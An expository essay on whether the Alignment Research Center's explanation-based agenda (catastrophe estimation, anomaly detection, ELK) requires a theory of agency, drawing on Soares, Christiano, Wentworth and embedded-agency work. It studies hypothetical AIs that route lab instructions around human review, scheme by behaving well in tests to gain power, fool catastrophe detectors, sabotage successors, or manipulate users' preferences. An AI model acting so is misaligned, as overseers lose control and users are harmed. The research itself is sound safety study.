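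Soares describes an imaginary AI that sends instructions to a laboratory and treats the delays caused by its operators' review as an obstacle. Its training has made it unable to think about getting around the review, so its reasoning keeps stalling. It then tries a method that has worked on other difficult problems, which is to restate the problem in abstract terms and solve that version. When translated back, the solution happens to avoid careful review. Soares calls the story fanciful and expects real cases to look stranger. He also doesn't claim that the problem is insoluble, since one could build an AI for which deceiving people really would not help, or understand its thinking well enough to notice when ordinary methods are combining dangerously.

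Smith and colleagues also consider a chess program that searches many moves ahead. It may use a particular tactic so often that an opponent can plan for it, although nothing in the program represents the tactic. The search produces each instance separately. If deception were like this, a detector trained on the activations in known cases might find nothing that the next case shares. Smith and colleagues don't think a language model works exactly this way, but they offer the program as proof that a regular pattern of behavior need not have a common internal cause.

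Both arguments count against looking for a deceptive component, but less clearly against mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for a change in how a result comes about. In Soares's story, the laboratory normally carries out instructions because someone has read and approved them, but this time it does so although nobody has read them carefully. An explanation of the laboratory's behavior would include this difference even if all of the AI's thoughts were familiar. But an AI that combines its methods in new ways will do so every day, mostly for harmless reasons, and the false alarms that Matolcsi fears would return. Soares did not intend the essay as a critique of work on eliciting latent knowledge, and he thinks a worst-case solution to that problem would teach people something about the problem in his essay. Xu, who read a draft, saw the story as an AI failing to understand the consequences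 of its own actions. Soares disagreed, saying that the hard part is making an AI care about reporting its reasoning.

By 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described its aim differently. In the center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer writes of breaking a frightening object into pieces "that can't conspire against you". He agrees with Soares that deception lies in how components interact. A single neuron can't be deceptively aligned, so checking a model one neuron at a time wouldn't reveal whether the whole model is. Winer therefore wants pieces that are both simple and independent of one another, meaning that a clever observer with limited computing power would see no correlation between them.

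Independence matters because uncorrelated errors partly cancel. If an estimate is the sum of a million terms, each typically off by 1, the total is typically off by about 1,000 when the errors are uncorrelated, but can be off by a million when they all go in the same direction. The pieces Winer has in mind are terms in an estimate of what the model will do, and need not correspond to the model's thoughts. Such an estimate could in principle include the effect of harmless steps that cause harm together, without anyone finding a step to call deceptive. But someone still has to find the decomposition, and so far ARC can do that mainly for networks with random weights, which have not learned any steps that could combine this way.

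### What an explanation may leave unexplained

When it comes to finding explanations, Matolcsi worries most about facts that a model has picked up from the world. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama". The full reason includes the 2008 election and the history that led to it, none of which is in the network. An explanation of the network therefore has to treat the pairing as a brute fact, or what ARC calls an empirical regularity. The danger, as with the value of a queen in chess, is that the explanation might also treat "the model behaves well in tests" as a brute fact.

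The search for explanations has a limited budget, which ARC thinks of as a fraction of the computation used to train the model. Capacity allocation is the problem of spending that budget on the right things. Matolcsi concludes that ARC needs a language of explanations in which "Obama follows Barack" works like an axiom, so that the search doesn't try to explain it further. The same language has to make it easy to break a scheming model's good behavior down into "it wants power" and "behaving well in tests will help it get power". He doubts that such a language is possible.

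Matolcsi can't simply ask for the deepest explanation available. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting them. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better. But a search that rewards such connections might run out of computing resources rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model never knew, before it finds anything relevant to deception. One could limit the explanation to what the model itself understands. However, ARC was then studying tiny networks that pick the second-largest number from a list, and he sees no sense in asking what such a network understands.

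One reader of his post answered that gradient descent already memorizes "Obama" and finds general rules for falling fruit without anyone specifying when to do which, so a search for explanations might learn to do the same. The analogy is weaker for scheming, where it matters most. Gradient descent finds whatever improves the model's performance, but the search would have to find an explanation of scheming even if that explanation improved nothing that the model's training measures.

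In its 2026 reply, ARC says that it no longer needs capacity allocation for the model itself, because explanations are now supposed to cover all the structure the model has learned. Such explanations would need no special rule favoring wants and plans. If a model behaves well because it expects to gain power, the computation responsible is part of the learned structure, so the explanation should include it.

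ARC proposes favoring simple facts about the world. "Obama follows Barack" is simple to state. "This model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself, because stating it requires describing the model. A learning method that selects for simple facts would therefore not adopt it as a basic fact, and would search for smaller facts from which the model's behavior follows. ARC admits that a version of the allocation problem remains, because someone still has to decide which facts about the world to model. ARC has not tested the proposal, and can't until it can explain trained networks in purely computational settings.

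ARC acknowledges that the new answer makes the plan more ambitious. Under it, no one has to tell the search in advance what deception looks like, provided the search can find everything. If the search has to stop early, someone must again decide what to look for first, and "what does this model want?" is an obvious candidate. An automatic search would need that question in a form a computer can use.

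In late 2022, ARC devoted about a third of its research to developing a method of detecting anomalies using explanations. By 2026 the method still had no precise conjecture behind it, and Winer lists it as an optional part of the plan. He writes that it would cure deceptive alignment if it worked, but that he can't begin to explain how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic. The main plan is now to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and to train it until the estimate is acceptably low. The estimate doesn't describe what the model believes or intends, but someone has to define a catastrophe.

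## Whether explanation programs inherit the problems of agent foundations

According to premise 3, anyone who uses goal concepts in a formal explanation needs a formal theory of them. If so, ARC can't finish its work until somebody solves problems that have held up agent foundations for years. Most of these problems concern what an agent should believe or do, whereas ARC only wants to estimate what a network will do. A few still arise in ARC's plan, mostly at steps that have little to do with explaining a search.

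### An agent inside its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the field's open problems with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He interacts with it only through the screen and the controller, so he can treat it as a function that turns button presses into pictures. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same stuff, and has to treat her own choice as one more fact about it.

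Theorists understand Alexei fairly well. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a formal model of an agent like Alexei. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to those generated by shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so AIXI can't be part of any environment it considers.

Emmy has trouble even with a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. Suppose she is a program that knows its own code. She searches for proofs about what each choice would bring, takes the five if she can prove that it pays more, and otherwise takes the ten. Let *P* be the statement "if she takes the five she gets $5, and if she takes the ten she gets $0". If *P* has a proof, Emmy will find it, given enough time, and take the five. *P* is then true, because she does get $5, and because logic counts an "if" statement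 as true whenever its first half is false. So a proof of *P* would make *P* true, and Emmy can prove that this is so. With □ for "there is a proof that", Löb's theorem states

□(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*,

so Emmy can prove *P*, and she takes the five dollars. Knowing her own behavior has stopped her from working out what would happen if she behaved differently.

The size of the world causes other difficulties. An agent that learns by Bayes' rule starts with a list of hypotheses and comes to trust those that predict well. Emmy is too small to store even one complete hypothesis about a world that contains her, so the truth isn't on her list. She may still predict well. If she gives a hypothesis *h* a starting probability *p*(*h*), her predictions will never be more than log₂(1/*p*(*h*)) bits worse than those of *h*, which is about 10 bits for a probability of one in a thousand. But because the truth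 is missing from her list, nothing guarantees that she will be right about things she can't observe, such as whether there is a diamond behind the picture of one. She is also uncertain about logic, because she doesn't have time to work out everything that follows from her beliefs, such as the trillionth digit of pi, as a perfect Bayesian would.

An agent's goals may refer to things that a better theory of the world leaves out. Demski and Garrabrant point out that people value things like tables and chairs, which don't appear in a list of particles, and that this is why their values survived the discovery of modern physics. An agent would need descriptions of the world at several levels and a way to move between them, even where they contradict one another.

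Emmy may also want to build a more capable successor or to learn, and both raise much the same problem. She has to trust the successor, or her future self, without being able to predict what it will do. An agent that trusts its future self because it trusts its own reasoning runs into Löb's theorem again and becomes inconsistent. One that trusts its future self for no reason can put a task off forever, because it always expects to do it later.

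Finally, a system that searches a large space of programs may produce a learned optimizer whose aim differs from the system's. Demski and Garrabrant classify an algorithm as optimization if one can "naturally" interpret it as doing significant work to find something that scores highly. They admit that the term is ambiguous, and a person has to judge which interpretations are natural. Of their problems, this one comes closest to premise 3, because a computer looking for optimizers would need a definition that doesn't rely on that judgment.

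### Which problems reappear in ARC's plan

In the Alignment Research Center's 2026 account, Winer divides the plan into steps: recording structure during training, describing the inputs the model will receive, estimating how often the model will cause a catastrophe, and training the model to lower that estimate. Someone also has to supply a mathematical function that scores the model's outputs or the resulting states of the world.

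| Problem | Does it reappear? | Where and in what form | ARC's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a subsystem an optimizer | Partly | Recording structure: the record must cover any search the model learns | Record all structure, without labeling any of it a search |
| Matching concepts to the world | Yes | Scoring outcomes: a good world must score higher than one that looks good | Feedback that the model can't influence; anomaly detection, if anyone gets it to work |
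| Reasoning about oneself | In a different form | Training against the estimate, which then affects the network it describes | Update the explanation as training proceeds |
| Uncertainty about logic | Yes | Estimating what follows from the weights | Heuristic arguments that must do at least as well as sampling |
| A world too large to model | Yes | Describing real inputs | Learn the inputs from samples, starting from a prior |
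| Trusting successors | Partly | Estimating catastrophes: the model may corrupt or build another AI | Count sabotage of a newer model's training as a catastrophe; help an aligned AI with the rest |

ARC looks at the network from outside, so Emmy's difficulty with the two bills doesn't reappear in its original form. Demski and Garrabrant can explain exactly why a program like her takes the five dollars, although nobody has a satisfactory theory of how it should compare its options. Similarly, ARC would only have to estimate what a network's reasoning leads it to do, whether or not the reasoning is good. ARC's position is like Alexei's with his game, in that the network has definite inputs and outputs and anyone who has the weights can run it.

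But Alexei knows everything that follows from the rules of his game, whereas ARC's estimator doesn't compute everything that follows from the weights. Uncertainty about logic is therefore the problem in the table that reappears most directly, and it isn't specific to goals. Winer imagines a gambler with limited computing power who gives a 50 percent chance that the trillionth digit of pi is even and sees no connection between that digit and the next election. ARC's estimates rest on judgments of this kind. Demski and Garrabrant want to know what makes such judgments rational in general, while ARC requires only that they do at least as well as sampling, which researchers can test without answering the general question.

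The problem of a world too large to model reappears when ARC describes real inputs. Suppose inputs follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean, which is really 0, and a model fails whenever the input is above 3. The true failure rate is 0.135 percent. Counting failures among 100 inputs typically gives an estimate that is off by about 0.37 percentage points. Using the same inputs to estimate the mean, and calculating the failure rate from that, reduces the typical error to about 0.045 points, which is the advantage ARC hopes for. But if one input in a hundred comes from a second source centered on 5, the true failure rate is about 1.1 percent, and the calculation typically gives about 0.16 percent because it assumes a single bell curve. ARC accepts that it needs some prior assumptions about the inputs, and Winer says ARC has spent very little time on this step.

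Self-reference returns when engineers train the network against the estimate. Demski and Garrabrant describe someone mapping the final route of an unfinished road while the builders look at the map and deliberately build a different route. ARC's "train and explain" conjecture says that for every training algorithm *T* there is an explaining algorithm *E* that makes the estimates accurate on average. If the training uses the estimates, *T* depends on *E*. The conjecture still guarantees an explaining algorithm for this new *T*, but it may be different from *E*. ARC would need one *E* that keeps working when *T* trains against it. An algorithm that could explain any training run from its record would be enough, but the conjecture doesn't guarantee that one exists.

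Average accuracy also gives less protection once people select for low estimates. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a rule that picks at random from the best-looking fraction *f* of a trusted set of options. If the average error over the whole set is at most *c*, the options it picks can look better than they are by as much as *c*/*f* on average. For example, if the estimated chance of catastrophe is off by one in a million on average, and engineers keep only the safest-looking thousandth of the networks, the average error among those they keep could be one in a thousand. Gradient descent applies much stronger selection than that, so ARC needs an estimator that stays accurate even when training in effect selects for its errors.

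### The exchange of 2022

By 2022, researchers already disagreed about whether explanations could keep up with capable models. Soares expects a capable AI to take a "sharp left turn," in which its abilities start to carry over to many new kinds of problem but the good behavior that people trained into it does not. He reviewed a series of research plans and argued that almost none of them dealt with this. He critiques ELK (eliciting latent knowledge) through a dialogue with an imaginary version of Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, and warns that his imaginary opponents may hold cruder views than the real ones. The imaginary Greenblatt would train a reporter alongside the AI, on the theory that gradient descent can decode whatever it can create.

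Soares doubts that the reporter would keep working through the sharp left turn. The AI's new abilities might not come from gradient descent, just as people's technical knowledge accumulated in their culture and not in their genes, so gradient descent might be unable to correct the AI quickly. The AI might also develop concepts that the reporter can't interpret. Someone who scanned mammals' brains throughout their evolution might decode the visual cortex and think she was making good progress, but her methods might fail once one species invented language and began to think about topology. A reporter that did keep up would have to be very capable itself, so people would need a way to keep it honest through its own sharp left turn.

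Christiano replied that he often thinks about abilities with other origins, and listed four. A model might search internally for good hypotheses or policies. Patterns inside it might compete, so that those that gain influence come to dominate even though nothing in the model predicted it. The model might also reason about how to think better, or use new algorithms that bring their own dangers.

Christiano didn't think any of these problems was fatal. Aligning an internal search seemed to him very similar to aligning gradient descent, which is a search outside the model. Since people can't work on the internal search directly, gradient descent has to learn an aligned one. Training must therefore reward an aligned search, which must also be nearly as easy to learn as an unaligned one. He tentatively thought that ARC's methods would take care of the reward if they worked at all, but said it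 was hard to discuss the ease of learning before anyone knew what the finished method looked like. He thought competition among internal patterns might be trickier because the optimizer has less control over it. In an extreme case, a large enough network might be dangerous before any training, just because some patterns of activity win out over others while it processes a single input. He hoped that an aligned model would also try to reason about how to think in aligned ways. It might still fail when it used a new algorithm, but future humans may face the same problem, and he would prepare the AI for it as one would prepare them.

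The comparison with gradient descent supports ARC's case against premise 3, since engineers use gradient descent without a theory of agency. But they also write down the objective it optimizes. The learned optimizer looked like a special problem because nobody had done this for its internal search.

Christiano's main complaint was that Soares had been too vague. He wanted to know what computation the AI would be running after the turn, so that he could ask why that computation still worked in new situations and whether the reporter would work there too. When he tried this with examples he could write down, he saw no fatal problems. He anticipated the objection that real AI thinking would be too alien for such examples, and answered that one can imagine an AI that relies on some undiscovered fact about physics or mathematics and ask whether the method still works.

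John Wentworth, who studies how minds and machines come to represent abstract concepts, objected that Christiano was assuming away what might be the hardest part, finding a faithful, concrete statement of the problem. If that is most of the work, someone who only works on concrete problems will fail automatically. Wentworth thought that a pattern of similar failures is evidence even before anyone can formalize it. He compared ignoring such a pattern to saying that we have no idea whether an updated Covid vaccine works until a large clinical trial is complete. He also thought that Christiano's approach would produce plans that ignore unknown dangers.

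Christiano answered that by "concrete" he meant that one can tell a story in which a particular plan fails for a particular reason, not that the problem has been formalized. Researchers can do this for deceptive alignment, mismatched concepts, and AIs that exploit people's weaknesses in a debate. He said he would have taken the sharp left turn more seriously if it had been the common thread in many such stories, but existing plans fail for more basic reasons, which left no examples from which to infer it. On unknown dangers, he imagined a cryptographer who wants to fix a known way of intercepting messages, and a skeptic who tells her that the real difficulty is that security is hard. Someone, apparently Wentworth, replied that he basically accepted this, but elsewhere in the discussion Wentworth continued to argue that Christiano was leaving out useful evidence.

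Another reply, from someone speaking for the people working on ELK, questioned whether ELK was relevant to Soares's problem at all. They had never planned to rely on asking an AI whether it was being deceptive, because it might not know. They were comfortable not understanding most of an AI's thinking if they could get true answers to a narrow set of questions, enough to judge the consequences of its actions. ELK was meant to help people reward the right things, and Soares's problem seemed to belong to the separate question of whether the trained model then pursues those things. This is a good defense of ELK, but it doesn't cover the Alignment Research Center's later plan, which the center says would in principle flag deceptive alignment during training.

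In one respect Soares's objection is also stronger against the later plan. ARC wants the explanation to include every fact that the model learns in training. If the model learns that some chemicals would improve refrigerators but ruin the ozone layer, the estimate should take that into account. But if the model works out a fact after training and keeps it in its notes, that fact won't be in the explanation. The model's weights and inputs still determine what it does, because the notes are among its inputs, but its outputs now repeatedly come back as inputs. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC expects random recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every step, to be much more difficult than the random networks it can handle. Recurrent networks can in principle carry out any computation, and interesting structure arises in them far more easily. Later in 2022 Christiano agreed in principle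 that a model with only pencil and paper can think in ways that the model alone cannot, and that the combination could disempower people without representing that fact anywhere inside the model. One of Soares's objections therefore now has a concrete form, and ARC has yet to solve it.

### The charge of a shell game

Critics can accept all of Christiano's replies and still suspect that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has only moved the difficulty around. Christiano raises this objection himself in an essay for ARC. If the whole hard part of alignment lies in finding explanations, then solving the other parts of the plan achieves nothing. His strongest answer is that a formal definition of an explanation would at least make the search for one well-posed, which would be progress even if the search proved intractable.

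Agent foundations researchers defend their idealized models in a similar way. Demski and Garrabrant describe a theorist with an abstract program that no computer could run. When a programmer complains, the theorist replies that the program is meant to explain something that will also matter for programs people can run. A precise but intractable search problem could be useful for the same reason. Christiano suggests that it would show people what to measure when they judge less ambitious work on the insides of networks, and might reveal which cases are hard.

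He also argues that if the search fails, the cause may be more fundamental than a flaw in ARC's plan. If no efficient procedure can distinguish plans that keep people safe from plans that tamper with the sensors, then even someone with perfect labels for any number of complicated cases couldn't train a reporter. In an important sense, the model wouldn't know that it was tampering, so there would be no such knowledge to elicit. Christiano knew of no strong argument that an efficient procedure always exists, and no convincing counterexample. Other approaches that rely on distinguishing the two kinds of plan would have the same problem.

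This answer depends on its definitions, however. When Christiano wrote the essay, he expected significant progress within six months on defining explanations and on checking whether a behavior happens because of a given explanation. By 2026 ARC had finished neither, so the search for explanations of trained networks is not yet the well-posed problem that his answer describes. ARC has made more progress on estimation. The goal of doing at least as well as sampling on random networks is precise, and researchers have partly met it, which would be surprising if ARC were merely hiding the difficulty. But random networks contain no learned search, and the critics mostly suspect that the difficulty lies in learned structure.

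### Using a structure without a theory of it

An automatic search for explanations might keep a set of numbers that ranks outcomes because including it improves the estimates, without anyone recognizing it as a goal. Evolution similarly produced eyes that focus light without any animal knowing optics. Selection required only variation and that animals that saw better left more offspring. Every part of the resulting explanation would be formal, and a computer could check and apply it. ARC expects this kind of result and doesn't require its explanations to be readable.

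This is the best argument against premise 3, because a computer with the relevant numbers doesn't need a definition of a goal. To take a small example, researchers could predict the Sokoban network's route from its kernels, even though people can still reasonably disagree about whether it has an objective.

One of ARC's conjectures extends the principle of matching sampling from neural networks to all computer programs that stop within a million steps. A single estimator should be able to handle all of them, given a suitable explanation of each. Some of these programs plan, deceive or reason about themselves. If the conjecture is true, the estimator handles them the same way as the rest, and no separate theory of agency is needed. A critic could instead treat the lack of such a theory as a reason to doubt the conjecture, which ARC has confirmed only for a few kinds of random object.

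The comparison with eyes also has a weakness. Selection could improve eyes because animals with bad ones did worse in every generation. A search for explanations can test its estimates of common events by running the network, but nobody can test an estimate of a catastrophe that happens once in a billion runs, so the search has to rely on a general standard of what makes an explanation good. That standard would be a theory of explanation rather than of agency, and ARC doesn't have it in full. Evolution's products also fail in conditions where selection never tested them. Human vision is blurry under water, for example, which anyone who knows optics could have predicted. An explanation that contains a goal-like part only because it was useful in training could similarly fail in a new environment, unless the standard that selected it also holds there.

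Premise 3 is more plausible when researchers want to do more than estimate. Some hope to find the search inside a model and give it a different goal, which Christiano thinks would require a qualitatively different kind of understanding from the one ARC needs. Soares sets a similarly high standard for work on network internals. He wants tools that still work on an AI's difficult concepts after a sharp left turn, an AI designed so that people can aim it at something, and an understanding deep enough to do the aiming. People can't change a goal without knowing which part of the network is the goal and what it refers to, but they may not need to know this to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, provided they can say what a catastrophe is.

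### Defining a catastrophe

The simplest version of ARC's plan uses a catastrophe detector *C*, which looks at a model's output and returns 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. According to the Alignment Research Center, engineers could build one from a group of language models that carefully investigate whether the output is suspicious. They would then look for inputs on which the model *M* does badly and train it to do better on them, so as to reduce

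E[*C*(*M*(*x*))].

ARC's estimator is meant to calculate this average when catastrophes are too rare to sample. It may also have to cover inputs that nobody can produce. For instance, a model might misbehave only when it sees the factors of a particular 617-digit number that nobody knows how to factor.

A perfect estimator would still only estimate what the detector detects. If *r* is the rate of real catastrophes that *C* catches and *m* the rate of those it misses, the average is at least *r* and doesn't include *m* at all. Training can bring *r* down to zero and leave *m* unchanged, or even raise it if the model gets better at fooling *C*. ARC's proposed remedy is a second detector *A*, which returns 1 when *C* reports that all is well for an unusual reason. Engineers would then train the model to reduce

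E[max(*C*(*M*(*x*)), *A*(*x*))].

But nobody yet knows how to build *A*, the anomaly detector. Without it, an outcome counts as a catastrophe in practice only if the language models in *C* can recognize it as one.

Those language models would use ordinary human concepts, including concepts of agency. Winer counts coups as catastrophes, along with indirect dangers such as sabotaging the training of a newer model, which might then stage a coup. Sabotage is hard to define without mentioning someone's aims. This doesn't by itself require a theory, because a trained model, like a person, can apply the word "sabotage" without a definition. But ARC distrusts trained models in exactly the cases where another model is trying to fool them. It wants a formal explanation of *M* because *M*'s good behavior may be misleading, yet it relies on *C*'s informal judgment of what good behavior is. ARC plans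 to explain *C* too, but explaining how *C* reaches its verdicts won't show that they are right.

### Deciding what to align to

Somebody has to decide what a model should do beyond avoiding catastrophes. Winer, writing for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), calls this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. No short set of mathematical rules has captured morality, so the leading ideas are to defer to the user's future self or to the model's guess about an idealized version of that self. Winer prefers a modest version, in which an AI keeps its user safe, helps her learn about the world according to her present preferences, and leaves hard questions to her future self.

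The AI might then change the user to make her easier to please. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a drug that makes people want nothing except the drug. An AI that learns people's preferences as it goes and aims to satisfy them has a reason to hand out the drug. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that any simple fix will work, since in their experience a capable agent finds a way to corrupt whatever its designers mark as the source of value.

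One partial remedy is to change where the feedback comes from. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for a situation comes from that situation, so the drugged user reports that everything is wonderful. With decoupled feedback, information about that situation can come from other situations, such as from the same user before anyone gave her the drug. Winer proposes decoupled feedback for the same purpose, and describes the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good as a real technical problem. At this step, ARC faces the same problem as agent foundations and is considering one of the same remedies.

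Armstrong and Mindermann's result also matters more here than for explaining a network. Someone who wants to predict a network can describe it as pursuing a goal well or as pursuing the opposite goal as badly as possible, because both descriptions imply the same behavior. An AI meant to help a person has to choose between two such descriptions of that person, because advancing one goal frustrates the other. To choose, it needs assumptions about how people fall short of rationality, which it cannot learn by observing them. A general theory of agency might provide these assumptions, but people help one another using rough, mostly shared ones, which a model trained on human writing may also learn. It is unclear how well those assumptions would work for an AI that can change what people want.

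Any theory this step requires would be about human goals and would not help explain why a network searches as it does, so ARC can keep improving its estimators without it. Winer suspects the tools, if they work, could train a model toward either of the leading ideas, but he says ARC hasn't worked out how and won't be able to test the techniques for years.
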